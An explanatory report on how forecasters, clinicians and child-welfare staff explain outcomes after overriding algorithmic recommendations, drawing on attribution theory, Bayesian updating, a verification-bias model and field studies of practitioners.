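# How decision-makers explain the outcomes of algorithmic advice they override

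## What is there to explain after someone overrides an algorithm?

Many people, including doctors, judges and company forecasters, now receive forecasts or recommendations from algorithms and sometimes override them. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes an algorithm as something that takes in inputs, runs a computation on them and produces an output such as a predicted outcome, a probability or a recommendation. People who override an algorithm may later learn the outcome, and they usually have some explanation of what caused it. Psychologists call such an explanation an attribution. Attribution research is decades old, but few studies appear to have asked people to explain an outcome after they had overridden an algorithm, so much of the relevant evidence comes from similar situations.

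In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) imagine a demand planner whose software forecasts sales of 600 units. The planner raises the forecast to 650, but actual sales are 580. The software missed by 20 units and the planner by 70, having adjusted the forecast in the wrong direction. The planner may have expected too much of a promotion, the software may handle this product well, or sales may have dipped by chance in a month when 650 was a sensible guess. The figures are consistent with all three explanations, and the one the planner chooses will affect what happens the next time the software forecasts 600.

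An override is a decision that departs from an algorithm's recommendation, wholly or in part. A planner who expects 700 but changes the software's 600 to 650 has still overridden it. A disagreement case is one in which the person's own judgement differs from the algorithm's recommendation. The two often overlap, but a planner who expects 700 and leaves the 600 alone has disagreed without overriding, and people also override without disagreeing. Fildes and Goodwin found this at a national retailer, one of four British-based companies they studied. Upward adjustments there raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%, but the forecasters were often estimating a level of demand that sales had only a small chance of exceeding, so that the shops would not run out. Explaining why an override went wrong therefore requires knowing its purpose. A forecaster who raised 500 to 550 to avoid running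 out may have agreed that 500 was the most likely figure, and sales of 490 would not show that the override had failed.

An outcome record links the recommendation, the decision taken and the result. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) call the forecasting version a "triple" (system forecast, final forecast, actual value) and assembled about 66,000 of them. Firms do not always keep the system forecast. *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2021) is a fifteen-year case study of a pharmaceutical company. Managers there had kept no record of the software's original forecasts, so the researchers had to simulate them with a different package.

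The last basic term is capability belief, a person's estimate of how often, and in which cases, the algorithm is right. For example, a planner can think the software is reliable in an ordinary month but useless in a month when prices rise, and one bad result may be relevant to only one of those opinions.

### Kinds of cause

The psychologist Fritz Heider, who founded attribution research, held that ordinary people look for causes much as scientists do. He said that people trace the result of an action to "factors within the person and factors within the environment" (quoted in Bernard Weiner's *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, 1985). Weiner kept this internal–external division, which he called locus, and added two more dimensions.

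Causes differ in stability, meaning whether they last. Someone who rows across a lake successfully may credit the narrowness of the lake or a helpful wind. Both causes are external, but the lake will be just as narrow tomorrow, while the wind may change. Causes also differ in controllability, meaning whether someone could have chosen to change them. Tiredness and lack of effort are both internal and temporary, but a person can decide to try harder and mostly cannot decide to be less tired.

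Weiner linked the stability of a cause to expectations. People who attribute an outcome to a lasting cause expect it again with more confidence, while those who attribute it to a passing cause may keep the same expectation or even shift it the other way. Earlier theorists, including Julian Rotter, had attributed this effect to locus, because people raise their expectations after succeeding at games of skill (an internal cause) but often do not after winning at games of chance (an external one). Weiner replied that skill and luck differ in stability as well as locus, so the comparison cannot show which one produces the effect. He listed a dozen studies in which expectations followed stability, and conceded that no single study was definitive, though he found their consistency compelling. In a later review, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, he called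 the link definitively replicable. Weiner was judging his own theory, however, and most of the dozen studies used students doing puzzles, taking exams or imagining hypothetical tasks.

One application he cites is closer to the case of software. Buyers who blamed a faulty product on a bad company expected more trouble and wanted their money back, while those who blamed a bad shipment expected the next item to be fine and preferred an exchange. Both groups had the same faulty product, but their beliefs about the maker differed because of the explanation.

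Weiner's scheme needs some care when applied to overrides. A student explaining an exam result has only one performer to consider, whereas an override involves both the person's judgement and the algorithm's output. The label "external" groups the algorithm with the market, the weather and the sales department, so an observer who knows only that a planner blamed something external can infer very little about the planner's capability belief. The observer also needs to know whether the cause involves the algorithm and whether the planner expects it to last.

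Self-serving bias is the tendency to credit oneself for successes and blame failures on outside causes. According to Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory*, a 2020 meta-analysis of 69 studies found that the bias was moderate in size and depended on conditions.

### The explanations open to the planner

The table below lists explanations for a failed override, where each fits in Weiner's scheme, and what each would mean for the algorithm if true. Data shift, one of the entries, is a change in the cases or their causes that makes an algorithm's past accuracy a poor guide to its present accuracy.

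| Explanation for the failed override | In Weiner's terms | What it implies about the algorithm's future accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| My judgement was worse | Internal; lasting if the planner lacks a skill, passing if it was an off day | No direct change. If the weakness lasts, following the algorithm becomes the better bet on similar cases |
| The algorithm is good | External, lasting | It should do well again on cases like this one |
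| It was chance | External, passing | No change. The same recommendation could as easily have missed |
| The data have shifted | External; lasting if the new conditions persist | Uncertain. Its earlier record counts for less, and one near hit does not replace that record |
| This case was special | External, passing | No change on ordinary cases |
| Others carried the decision out badly | External; colleagues could have controlled it | No change, because the result was not a fair test |

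Only the explanation "the algorithm is good" directly raises the planner's estimate of the algorithm. "My judgement was worse" can change what the planner does next without changing that estimate, because the decision to follow advice depends on how the adviser compares with the planner. The remaining explanations give the planner no reason to think better of the algorithm, but that does not make them excuses. Sales figures are noisy, so chance will often be the correct explanation.

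Forecasters seem reluctant to blame bad luck, however. Fildes and Goodwin's 2007 study describes people who readily explained every movement in a sales graph, even random ones. They might say that customers stocked up because they expected a price increase, and that the same expectation had not led customers to stock up the year before because interest rates were high. So a planner facing the 580 may be less inclined to blame bad luck than the self-serving bias would suggest, and more inclined to name a particular event, though neither explanation would credit the software.

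Explanations that blame colleagues can sometimes be checked. A planner might say, for example, that a promotion worked but later than planned. More than a third of the upward adjustments at the three companies other than the retailer went in the wrong direction, and Fildes and Goodwin tested whether planners had misjudged when promotions would take effect. They found no evidence of this and thought the most likely cause was misplaced optimism, which belongs in the table's first row. A stockout could also explain a low result. If the warehouse held only 580 units, sales of 580 are a poor measure of demand, and the pharmaceutical company's logistics managers corrected their sales history for this problem. But if colleagues regularly deliver less than they promise, blaming them is no reason to ignore the result. Past sales already include the shortfalls, so a forecast that extrapolates from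 those sales may allow for the problem better than the planner does.

If sales had instead reached 660, the planner would have missed by 10 and the software by 60. The explanation "My judgement was better" is a reason to override again on similar cases, but only "The algorithm is poor" is a reason to expect less accuracy from the software. People may settle on that second explanation too quickly, since Sunstein and Gaffe list a harsher reaction to algorithmic than to human error among the sources of algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgement even where algorithms generally do better. If the result was due to chance, there is again no reason to change expectations. If the data have shifted, the software will probably keep missing until someone refits the model, whereas if this was a special case, its accuracy should recover once the event is over. Colleagues may also have affected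 the result. If the sales team saw the 650 forecast and worked harder to reach it, their effort helped to make the override accurate, and the software's 600 might have been right if nobody had changed it.

### Reasons, explanations and blame

A planner who types "promotion" next to an override of 650 has given a reason for overriding. If the same planner sees the result of 580 a month later and says that a competitor cut its prices, the planner is explaining the result. A sales director who reads both and says the planner should have known better is assigning blame. People mix reasons, explanations and blame in conversation, and a single sentence can contain more than one. This report is about the explanation that the person who made the override gives after learning the result.

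People have their reasons for an override before they know the outcome, so they cannot fit those reasons to it, though the reasons may still be poor. In a conference abstract on what prompts adjustments, Fildes and Goodwin mention information from sales and marketing, but also a large error in the previous forecast and a bias towards optimism. A written reason would let planners compare what they expected with what they say afterwards. Fildes and Goodwin report a survey in which 69% of companies claimed to catalogue their reasons, but none of the companies the two researchers observed did so effectively. Many entries were in unintelligible shorthand. Without a usable record, a later explanation can replace the original reason unnoticed. Hindsight makes this easier, because a random dip looks more predictable once it has happened.

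The pharmaceutical company's review meetings offer related but indirect evidence. Managers went over the last three months of demand and looked for a cause behind every rise and fall. Asked why demand was higher in November than in October, one manager said that wholesalers normally build up stock then, and added, "Having said that we didn't last year, did we?" The exchange shows how loosely an after-the-fact explanation can fit the data. But the managers in it were explaining demand, not a forecast they had changed and got wrong. Explaining such a forecast would have put their own judgement in question.

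Blame depends heavily on whether a person could control the cause of a failure. In Weiner's account, onlookers hold people much more responsible for failing through lack of effort than through a poor strategy, since nobody knowingly chooses a bad strategy. Blame also affects which overrides people make. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large adjustments only for very good reasons because senior managers may blame them if a big change goes wrong. In the pharmaceutical case, Fildes and Goodwin observe that making overrides easy served the vendor's interests, partly because users who had altered a forecast were less likely to blame the system for the error. These accounts don't establish what planners privately believe about the software, and planners who expect blame have a motive to say something different from what they believe.

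### The broken leg

Sometimes a person is clearly right to override an algorithm. The standard example comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist whose 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. A formula gives a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but any sensible person who had just heard that he broke his leg would reject that prediction.

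The broken leg is private information, a relevant fact that the person knows and the algorithm does not use. The override is a good one because the fact is certain, its effect on cinema-going is nearly certain, and it is rare enough that the formula's data would include few cases like it. The equivalent in demand forecasting is an upcoming event, such as an unusual promotion, with little or no history from which to estimate its effect. A forecaster who knows about the event can improve on the statistical forecast by adjusting it.

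When the professor stays at home with a broken leg, "this case was special" is the right explanation, and the formula remains as accurate as before for professors without broken legs. People do not always separate an algorithm's failure in a special case from its accuracy in ordinary ones. At the pharmaceutical company, the software's visible failures around special events apparently also lowered managers' opinion of it in ordinary months, when its errors came from unpredictable noise.

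People can make almost any case look special. Gordon Allport, a psychologist whom Meehl quotes, objected to inferring an individual's chances from a group's. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. Fully accepted, that objection would justify an override every time and a special-case explanation after every failure. Meehl's example justifies an override only when someone can name in advance a particular fact with a large and well-understood effect.

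Meehl concluded that the evidence strongly favoured statistical prediction, and *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, judged that this conclusion "has stood up extremely well". Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) gathered 67 studies from 56 years of research on mental health practitioners and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate overall, with a 13% gain in the most stringent sample. Comparing clinicians with formulas does not test a clinician who sees the formula's answer and chooses when to depart from it, so these results cannot show how often a claimed broken leg is real. Research on forecasting comes closer to such a test. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of relevant information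 the algorithm lacked. More often they appeared to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

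## What could override outcomes teach in principle?

Forecasters who respond mostly to uninformative cues could discover this by recording whether they or the software did better in each disagreement with a known result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives how much each result should change a belief about capability. The following example uses invented numbers to show what a careful reasoner would conclude from a set of outcomes, and then how each explanation of those outcomes would change the conclusion.

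### Keeping score

Suppose a planner and the software each predict whether demand for a product will exceed 600 units this month. The answer is yes or no, so whenever they disagree exactly one of them is right. (Numerical forecasts are messier. If sales are 580, forecasts of 600 and 650 are both wrong, and the planner would have to count the closer one as the winner.)

The planner considers two hypotheses, that the software wins 70% of disagreements and that it wins 30%. The planner is sceptical and gives the 70% hypothesis a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A win for the software is 7/3 times as likely under the 70% hypothesis as under the 30% one, so each win multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each loss divides them by 7/3. After twenty disagreements, the software has won 14 and lost 6. The six losses cancel six of the wins, and the remaining eight wins multiply the odds by (7/3)⁸, or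 about 879. The odds on the 70% hypothesis are then about 98 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

Twenty outcomes are enough to overturn that much scepticism. Planners who reasoned just as correctly from the same record would reach only 90% if they started at 1%, and would still be slightly below 50% if they started at 0.1%.

The result also depends on the hypotheses being far apart. If the planner's alternative were that the software wins half of all disagreements, the same 14 wins and 6 losses would multiply the odds by only about 5, raising a belief of 10% to about 37%. Twenty cases can make it very unlikely that the software usually loses, but still leave open whether it is better than the planner or just as good.

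Finally, the outcomes of overrides only show how the planner and the software compare with each other. Suppose each makes 100 predictions and they disagree on 20, with the software right on 14 of those and the planner on 6. On the other 80 they are right or wrong together, so overall the software is right exactly 8 more times than the planner. If both were right on 72 of the 80, the software has 86 correct predictions and the planner 78. If both were right on only 40, the totals are 54 and 46. The planner therefore cannot choose between "the algorithm is good" and "my judgement was worse" from the disagreements alone, and has to look at the cases where nobody overrode anything.

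### What each explanation does to the score

Attributing outcomes to chance slows learning but does not reverse it, provided the planner does so for wins and losses alike. If half of all outcomes are coin tosses and the planner cannot tell which, software that would otherwise win 70% of disagreements wins 60%, and software that would otherwise win 30% wins 40%. Each net win then multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 7/3, and the 14–6 record raises the planner's belief from 10% to about 74%.

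But they can slow it down a great deal. To reach 99%, the planner now needs 17 net wins instead of 8. Noise also makes net wins rarer, so collecting 17 would take about 85 disagreements. A planner who disagreed with the software once a month would need about seven years.

"This case was special" works differently because it applies only to particular cases. Suppose the planner can identify ten of the twenty outcomes as uninformative, for example because the warehouse flooded or a customer entered an order twice. If the other ten split 7–3, belief rises to about 77%, slightly higher than the 74% above, because the planner now knows which outcomes to ignore. But the planner has to pick out the special cases without regard to who turned out to be right.

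Suppose instead that the planner accepts every loss by the software as fair but finds reasons to dismiss some of its wins. Dismissing 8 of the 14 wins leaves a record of 6–6, and belief stays at 10%. Dismissing 10 leaves 4–6, and belief falls to about 2%, even though the software won more than twice as often as it lost. In general, if the software wins 70% of the time, dismissing 4 in 7 of its wins stops learning on average. If the planner dismisses a larger share, more experience increases the planner's confidence in the wrong conclusion.

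The fraction of the software's wins that a planner would have to dismiss to learn nothing depends on how good the software is. It is 8 in 9 for software that wins 90% of disagreements, but only 1 in 3 for software that wins 60%. Selective dismissal is therefore most damaging when the algorithm is only modestly better than the person. Individual dismissals are also hardest to fault in that case, because the person often does win.

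Exaggerating losses has the same effect as dismissing wins. A planner who accepts all the 70% software's wins but counts each of its losses as 2⅓ losses also learns nothing on average. The harsher reaction to algorithmic error that Sunstein and Gaffe describe could therefore keep a planner from learning even if they never explain away a win.

A data shift removes the value of the old record. If the planner announces after every five disagreements that the market has changed, the earlier results are thrown out and belief goes back to 10%. Software that wins 70% of the time gains two net wins per five cases on average, which would lift belief only to about 38%. The net wins in an actual run of five are always an odd number, so a 3–2 run gives 21% and a 4–1 run gives 59%. If the 14–6 record consisted of two runs of 3–2 and two of 4–1, the planner would never get past 59%. The resets don't favour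 the planner over the software, and a planner who reset just as often after the software's losses would have the same problem.

Sometimes the market really has changed. *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of research on judgement (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981), gives the example of the car maker Chrysler, which had recently made large losses. Someone who thinks a stable process produced the losses should expect profits to return towards their average, while someone who thinks management and market conditions are deteriorating should expect even larger losses. Each prediction is correct given its hypothesis, and the losses alone do not show which hypothesis is right. A planner who declares a shift after one surprising result may therefore be making a reasonable guess, but one who declares a shift every five cases is in effect claiming that the software's record can never be evidence of how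 good its advice is.

### When an override hides its own result

The planner in these examples sees the demand figure whichever forecast the company used, at least as long as the product stays in stock. A doctor deciding on a biopsy, which means taking a tissue sample to test for disease, is worse placed. If she takes no sample, she may never find out whether the patient needed one. The management scientists de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, modelled her position mathematically. A machine advises the doctor on one patient after another, and she does not know whether it is a "better" machine, whose advice should prevail over her own opinion, or a "worse" one, whose advice should not. With each patient the model goes through the same steps:

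1. The doctor forms her own opinion on whether the patient needs a biopsy, and the machine makes its recommendation.
2. She combines the two into a probability of disease, giving the machine more weight the more strongly she believes it is the better kind.
3. She takes the biopsy if that probability reaches a fixed threshold.
4. If she takes the biopsy, she learns whether the machine was right and updates her belief about it by Bayes' rule. If she does not, her belief stays where it was.

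The stakes are high, so the doctor does what seems best for each patient and never takes a biopsy just to test the machine. In step 4, she learns whether the machine was right only if she acts, a restriction the researchers call verification bias. The term was already in use in medicine, and *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* cites a 1993 article on verification bias in paediatric studies of diagnostic tests.

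The two possible overrides have very different consequences for learning.

| Machine recommends | Doctor decides | What she finds out about the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Biopsy | Whether it was right or raised a false alarm |
| No biopsy | Biopsy (override) | Whether it was right or missed a disease |
| Biopsy | No biopsy (override) | Nothing |
| No biopsy | No biopsy | Nothing |

A doctor who overrides an algorithm's advice finds out whether she or the algorithm was right if she acts, but not if she declines to act. When she declines, she has no outcome to explain, though she might still offer an explanation for a result she never saw.

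When the doctor and the machine disagree, her choice depends on her current belief. She follows the machine if she is fairly sure that it is better, and her own opinion if she is fairly sure that it is worse. If she is less sure, she takes a biopsy either only when both favour it or when at least one does, depending on how accurate each is. Her belief therefore determines which patients she tests, and so how that belief changes.

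#### Doubting forever

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the doctor correctly diagnoses 80% of patients with the disease and 80% of those without it. The machine is either better than her, at 90% for each group, or worse, at 70%. One patient in ten has the disease, and the doctor takes a biopsy whenever she puts the chance of disease at 10% or more. Each biopsy that shows the machine was right multiplies the odds that it is the better kind by 9/7, or about 1.3, and each one that shows it was wrong divides them by 3.

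Suppose the machine is the better kind and the doctor trusts it. Of every 100 patients, it recommends a biopsy for nine of the ten who have the disease and nine of the 90 who do not. She sees nine correct recommendations and nine false alarms. The machine also correctly clears 81 healthy patients, but she does not biopsy them, so those successes do not count. Since one false alarm outweighs four correct recommendations, her belief in the machine falls.

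Eventually her belief in the machine falls so far that she goes back to following her own opinion. She now takes about 26 biopsies per 100 patients. She chose those patients without the machine's help, so they include many for whom it recommended no biopsy, and she can check both its recommendations to biopsy and its recommendations not to. The machine is right about 23 times and wrong about 3 times, so her belief rises until she trusts it again, and then false alarms start to accumulate as before.

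This cycle never ends. de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that with a better machine the doctor's belief goes up and down forever if the share of patients who need a biopsy is at or below a certain threshold, and that above the threshold she learns the truth. The threshold comes from the average change in the logarithm of the odds, per patient, while she is following the machine:

p × h × log(h₁/h₂) + (1 − p) × f × log(f₁/f₂)

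Here p is the share of patients who need a biopsy, h is the share of those patients for whom the machine recommends one, and f is the share of the remaining patients for whom it recommends one. Subscripts 1 and 2 mark the rates of the better and worse machines, and h and f without subscripts are the rates of the machine she actually has. The term with h is positive, because correct recommendations raise her belief, and the term with f is negative. With the numbers above, the terms are about 0.023 and −0.099, so her belief drifts downwards. The two terms balance when about 33% of patients need a biopsy, and if the disease is rarer than that, she can never settle on trusting the better machine.

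Year after year, this doctor sometimes takes the machine's advice and sometimes rejects it. In the model, this reflects neither pride nor discernment, though a colleague might mistake it for either.

#### Trusting the wrong machine

With a worse machine, the danger instead arises when most cases call for action. Suppose that 80% of cases do, which is unlikely for biopsies but might be true of repairs to old equipment, and that the threshold for acting has risen to match. A supervisor who follows the worse machine through 100 cases sees 56 correct recommendations to act and only 6 false alarms. The machine also misses 24 cases, but the supervisor does nothing in those cases and so never discovers the mistakes. The supervisor comes to trust the machine more and keeps following it.

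de Véricourt and Gurkan show that above a second, higher threshold (about 65% with these numbers) a person supervising a worse machine always becomes certain in the end, but may become certain of the wrong thing. Which way it goes depends partly on luck in the early cases. If the machine starts badly, the supervisor goes back to relying on personal judgement, sees a fairer sample and correctly concludes that the machine is worse. If it starts well, the supervisor may never again look at the cases that would expose it. Below that threshold the supervisor always finds a worse machine out. Between 33% and 65%, then, the person learns the truth about either kind of machine.

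*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* distinguishes the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they use it. The environment is "kind" if the two match closely and "wicked" if they do not. The trusting supervisor's environment is wicked because the supervisor learns from cases where the machine recommended action but must judge the machine on all cases.

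#### How much of this is mistrust?

The doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's basic model has no bias against the machine. They also model a doctor who mistrusts it, in two ways. In one, she gives her own opinion extra weight when she decides. Within a certain range, this extra weight does not change the long-run results, because she needs a higher opinion of the machine before she follows it but sees the same kinds of cases once she does.

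The other kind of mistrustful doctor exaggerates the machine's errors when she updates her belief, much like the planner who counted each loss as 2⅓ losses. With the numbers used above for the rare disease, a doctor who gives the machine's errors more than about 2.1 times their proper weight stops going back and forth and becomes certain that the better machine is the worse one. But enough exaggeration also protects her from trusting a machine that really is worse.

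However, the bad results depend on a mistake by the model's doctor, who treats an unverified case as if it contained no information. With the numbers above, a better machine recommends against a biopsy for 82 patients in 100 and a worse one for only 66. A doctor who tracked those recommendations and compared them with her own opinions would have evidence about the machine without doing any biopsies. de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who uses this evidence fully always learns the truth. In the rare-disease example, she only needs to give unverified cases a little over 43% of their proper weight to end her doubts about a better machine.

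In the 2022 working-paper version, de Véricourt and Gurkan wrote of "fundamental limitations" in finding out whether machines decide better than experts. Given that proof, these limitations seem to lie mostly in how people use the available information, though they may still be hard to overcome in practice. The doctor in the model knows exactly how accurate she is and how accurate each kind of machine would be, and neither she nor the machine ever changes. A real doctor knows none of this, so she would find it much harder to infer anything from the number of patients a machine clears.

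*Machines can make better decisions than humans*, the announcement of the research by the business school ESMT Berlin, claims that the findings "clearly show" that mistrust is not always behind overrides. No doctors took part in the research, so it can show only that overriding need not come from mistrust. De Véricourt is more careful in the announcement, saying that mistrust "may not be the sole reason". The announcement also presents trust as the key to learning about a machine. That is an odd lesson to draw from this model, in which a doctor who always decides for herself and compares each biopsy with the machine's recommendation learns the truth about either machine at any rate of disease.

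### Successful overrides that prove nothing

Missing outcomes can also give people too much confidence in themselves. In 1978, before most of the research on algorithm aversion, Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people are so confident in judgements that studies show to be poor. They looked at decisions in which a person judges a case, acts on that judgement and later uses the outcome to evaluate the judgement. For example, an employer sees how the people she hired perform, but not how the people she rejected would have performed.

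Their formal model, as Einhorn and Hogarth later summarised it, includes several ways in which good outcomes can follow bad judgement. The simplest is a high base rate. Suppose that 80% of all applicants would do a job well, and that a manager sometimes hires people whom an algorithm advised against. If neither the algorithm's ratings nor the manager's predict performance, 80% of these hires will still succeed. The manager will remember many good hires whom the algorithm would have turned away. To judge the overrides, the manager would need to know how the algorithm's preferred candidates would have done in the same jobs, but those candidates now work elsewhere. Court and hiring records lack the same kind of information.

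The proportion of people selected also matters. A manager who hires only the few highest-rated applicants may see a high success rate even if the ratings are only loosely related to performance. The decision can also help produce the outcome. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who gives better service to the customers he believes will tip well. If better service brings bigger tips, his predictions will come true whether or not he has any talent for making them. Similarly, if the sales team works harder because the planner raised the forecast to 650, that extra work can help make the forecast come true.

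The waiter could test himself by giving poor service to some of the customers he expects to tip well and good service to some of the others. But if his judgement is accurate, the test will cost him money. Einhorn and Hogarth point out that a person who understands this might still reasonably choose not to learn. The doctor has a stronger reason not to test the machine, since she would have to do it on patients, either by taking biopsies she thinks unnecessary or by leaving out ones she thinks they need.

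Memory may add to the problem. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments with simulated opinion polls in which people stored outcomes as frequencies instead of probabilities. Turning a frequency into a probability takes the extra effort of attending to the times the event did not happen. If a manager recalls forty overrides that worked, that frequency is weak evidence about the manager's judgement without the number that failed. Adding that number helps little without the success rate of the candidates the manager passed over.

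Across a wide range of conditions, the model produced lasting overconfidence in poor judgement. Like the biopsy model, it shows what can happen but not how often. It also doesn't include an algorithm, so it explains why people might overrate their own judgement but not how they assess the advice they compare it with when they override.

### Failing to learn without a motive

A planner with no self-image to protect could still blame chance more often for defeats than for victories, because the defeats are more surprising. The planner who thinks that half of all outcomes are noise and gives the 70% hypothesis a probability of 10% expects the software to lose most disagreements that are not noise. Given those beliefs, the correct probability that a result was noise is about 60% when the software wins and about 43% when the planner wins. Blaming chance more often for defeats is therefore not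 enough to show self-serving bias.

This does no harm if the planner keeps every case in the record and lets each one move the odds by the factor of 1.5. It does harm if the planner discards the cases put down to chance and counts the rest at full value. If the 70% hypothesis is true, the software wins about 60 of 100 disagreements, noise included. If the planner discards results at the rates just given, about 24 of those wins and 23 of the losses remain. The remaining record is nearly balanced, so the planner learns almost nothing from it. The planner has used an existing belief to sort the evidence and then used the sorted evidence to support that belief. Pride could lead someone to do this, but so could ordinary carelessness.

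Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion, though it bears on overrides only indirectly. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020) gave people a simple problem in updating probabilities, followed by repeated feedback. Most participants in the main group began with base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how common something is when interpreting new evidence about it. Their learning was still slow and partial after 200 rounds. A comparison group had a similar opportunity to learn from feedback, but its version of the task left no room for that mistake. This design lets the researchers examine the effect of misunderstanding the task separately from the effect of too little feedback. Participants' professional competence was not at stake, though some may have felt attached to their first answers.

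People can also fail to collect the evidence. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) reports three experiments in which participants used five cues to judge whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could look up the answer of a statistical equation that judged 77% of the jurors correctly. They seldom looked, did worse than the equation and were highly overconfident. Someone who never looks at the recommendation has no disagreements with it to score, and so no failures to explain. It is hard to tell from this behaviour whether such overconfidence protects a person's self-image or is just a mistaken estimate.

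A person who still doubts a good algorithm after hundreds of outcomes may be protecting their self-image, but neither the doubt nor a habit of blaming chance when the algorithm does better is enough to prove it. Better evidence of that motive would be that the person explains the same outcomes differently when only the threat to their competence changes.

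## What do practitioners say about recommendations they rejected?

Real doctors and planners, unlike those in these models, have to explain themselves, and researchers have recorded what some of them say about advice they reject. Most of them spoke before anyone knew the outcome, so they were usually giving reasons for a decision and rarely explaining a result.

### Who spoke, and when

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians in the eastern United States to think aloud while choosing treatments on a screen for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The cases came from an archive of real hospital records. The clinicians had no algorithm for the first patient, then saw advice for the other three from a version of the AI Clinician, which uses past cases to estimate which doses of intravenous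 fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) give patients the best chance of survival. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done. Participants' choices fully matched the advice in about 42% of decisions, compared with 33% when they had not seen it. The procedure did not include telling participants what happened to the patients.

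Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at work in a large American teaching hospital. They spent more than 500 hours there over ten months, documented over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. One department used an AI tool to find lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Another used one to find breast cancer on mammograms, and a third used one to estimate "bone age", the maturity of a child's skeleton. In all three, radiologists judged the image first and then looked at the tool's result, which differed from their own judgment more often than not. They usually commented on the result immediately, long before anyone could know the patient's outcome.

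Call screeners on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take reports of possible abuse or neglect and recommend whether to investigate, and supervisors make the decision. Both see a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). A supervisor who overrides a high score may have to wait two years to find out whether the prediction came true.

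Researchers observed staff at the hotline office and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Those who recalled old cases described why a score had looked wrong at the time. One screener also saw a problem with the outcome the score predicts, which is a child's removal. Only the county can remove a child, so its involvement with a family raises the chance of a removal. If a supervisor overrides a high score and nobody investigates, the override has made removal less likely, however much danger the child is in.

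Demand planners are the only group here who routinely see results. Fildes and Goodwin interviewed forecasters at the four companies they studied and sat in on meetings where managers reviewed forecasts alongside recent sales. The pharmaceutical company held 17 such meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. But the managers there mostly explained sales rather than their own overrides.

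### "This case is different"

Clinicians and child-welfare workers say that the case in front of them has some feature the algorithm cannot take into account. Hotline staff described investigating a family despite its low score because the caller was worried about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no record of the visit. Staff also attributed some high scores to feuding parents, whose many reports against each other had raised the score. In both examples, the worker could name the missing fact before deciding, as Meehl's broken-leg case requires.

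Intensive-care clinicians made a similar claim with less support. Eleven of the 24 told Sivaraman and colleagues that they would want to examine the patient, for example by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. One said that a bedside visit would provide "one piece or two pieces of reliable, better quality data" than the algorithm had. That may well be true in a hospital, but nobody in the study could visit a bedside. The clinicians had roughly the same information as the model, so extra information cannot explain why they disagreed with it about these four patients. They were explaining why they would generally expect to do better than the algorithm in practice.

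The same clinician went further and called it "fraught" to use population estimates to treat an individual. This objection resembles Gordon Allport's objection to statistical prediction and has the same weakness.

Clinicians also rejected the model's advice because it treated a patient as an exception. In sepsis, clinicians usually give fluids first and add vasopressors if blood pressure stays low, and eight participants said they expected the model to follow the guidelines. When it recommended vasopressors early, one objected, "We never jump straight to vasopressors." But the guidelines allow for variation between patients, and Sivaraman and colleagues cite some evidence that early vasopressors can help. So the clinicians objected both when the model seemed too general for the individual patient and when it departed from standard care. Each objection can be reasonable, but someone who can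 choose between them after seeing the recommendation can always find a reason to reject it.

### Faulty inputs and odd outputs

Some complaints are easy to check. In one hotline case, staff thought a score was high mainly because the input wrongly included the child's father. Because he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and there was no other sign of immediate danger, they overrode the score. Anyone with access to the file could confirm where the father was and rerun the tool without him to see how much the score changed.

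Other complaints are about accurate inputs that the worker thinks should not count. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a research group's blog post about the same tool, quotes a worker who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". That could be true of one parent without being true of parents in general. Testing whether old convictions help predict which children a judge will remove would require the records of many families. GroupLens credits workers with reducing racial disparities in decisions made with the tool, which is a reason to value their judgement but does not show that old convictions are useless for prediction.

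Hotline staff also had to guess what had produced a score. The county told them little about how the tool worked because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. So staff experimented, for example by calculating a score with and without a particular relative. Many of their guesses were correct, such as that past reports raise the score, but others were wrong. Staff thought that a report with more people in it always scored higher, but the model lowers the score slightly for each additional child. One screener told the researchers that the allegations made no difference, then entered some new ones and saw the score go up. A worker who says "the score is only high because it's a big family" may therefore be sincere and know the family well, but misunderstand how the algorithm works.

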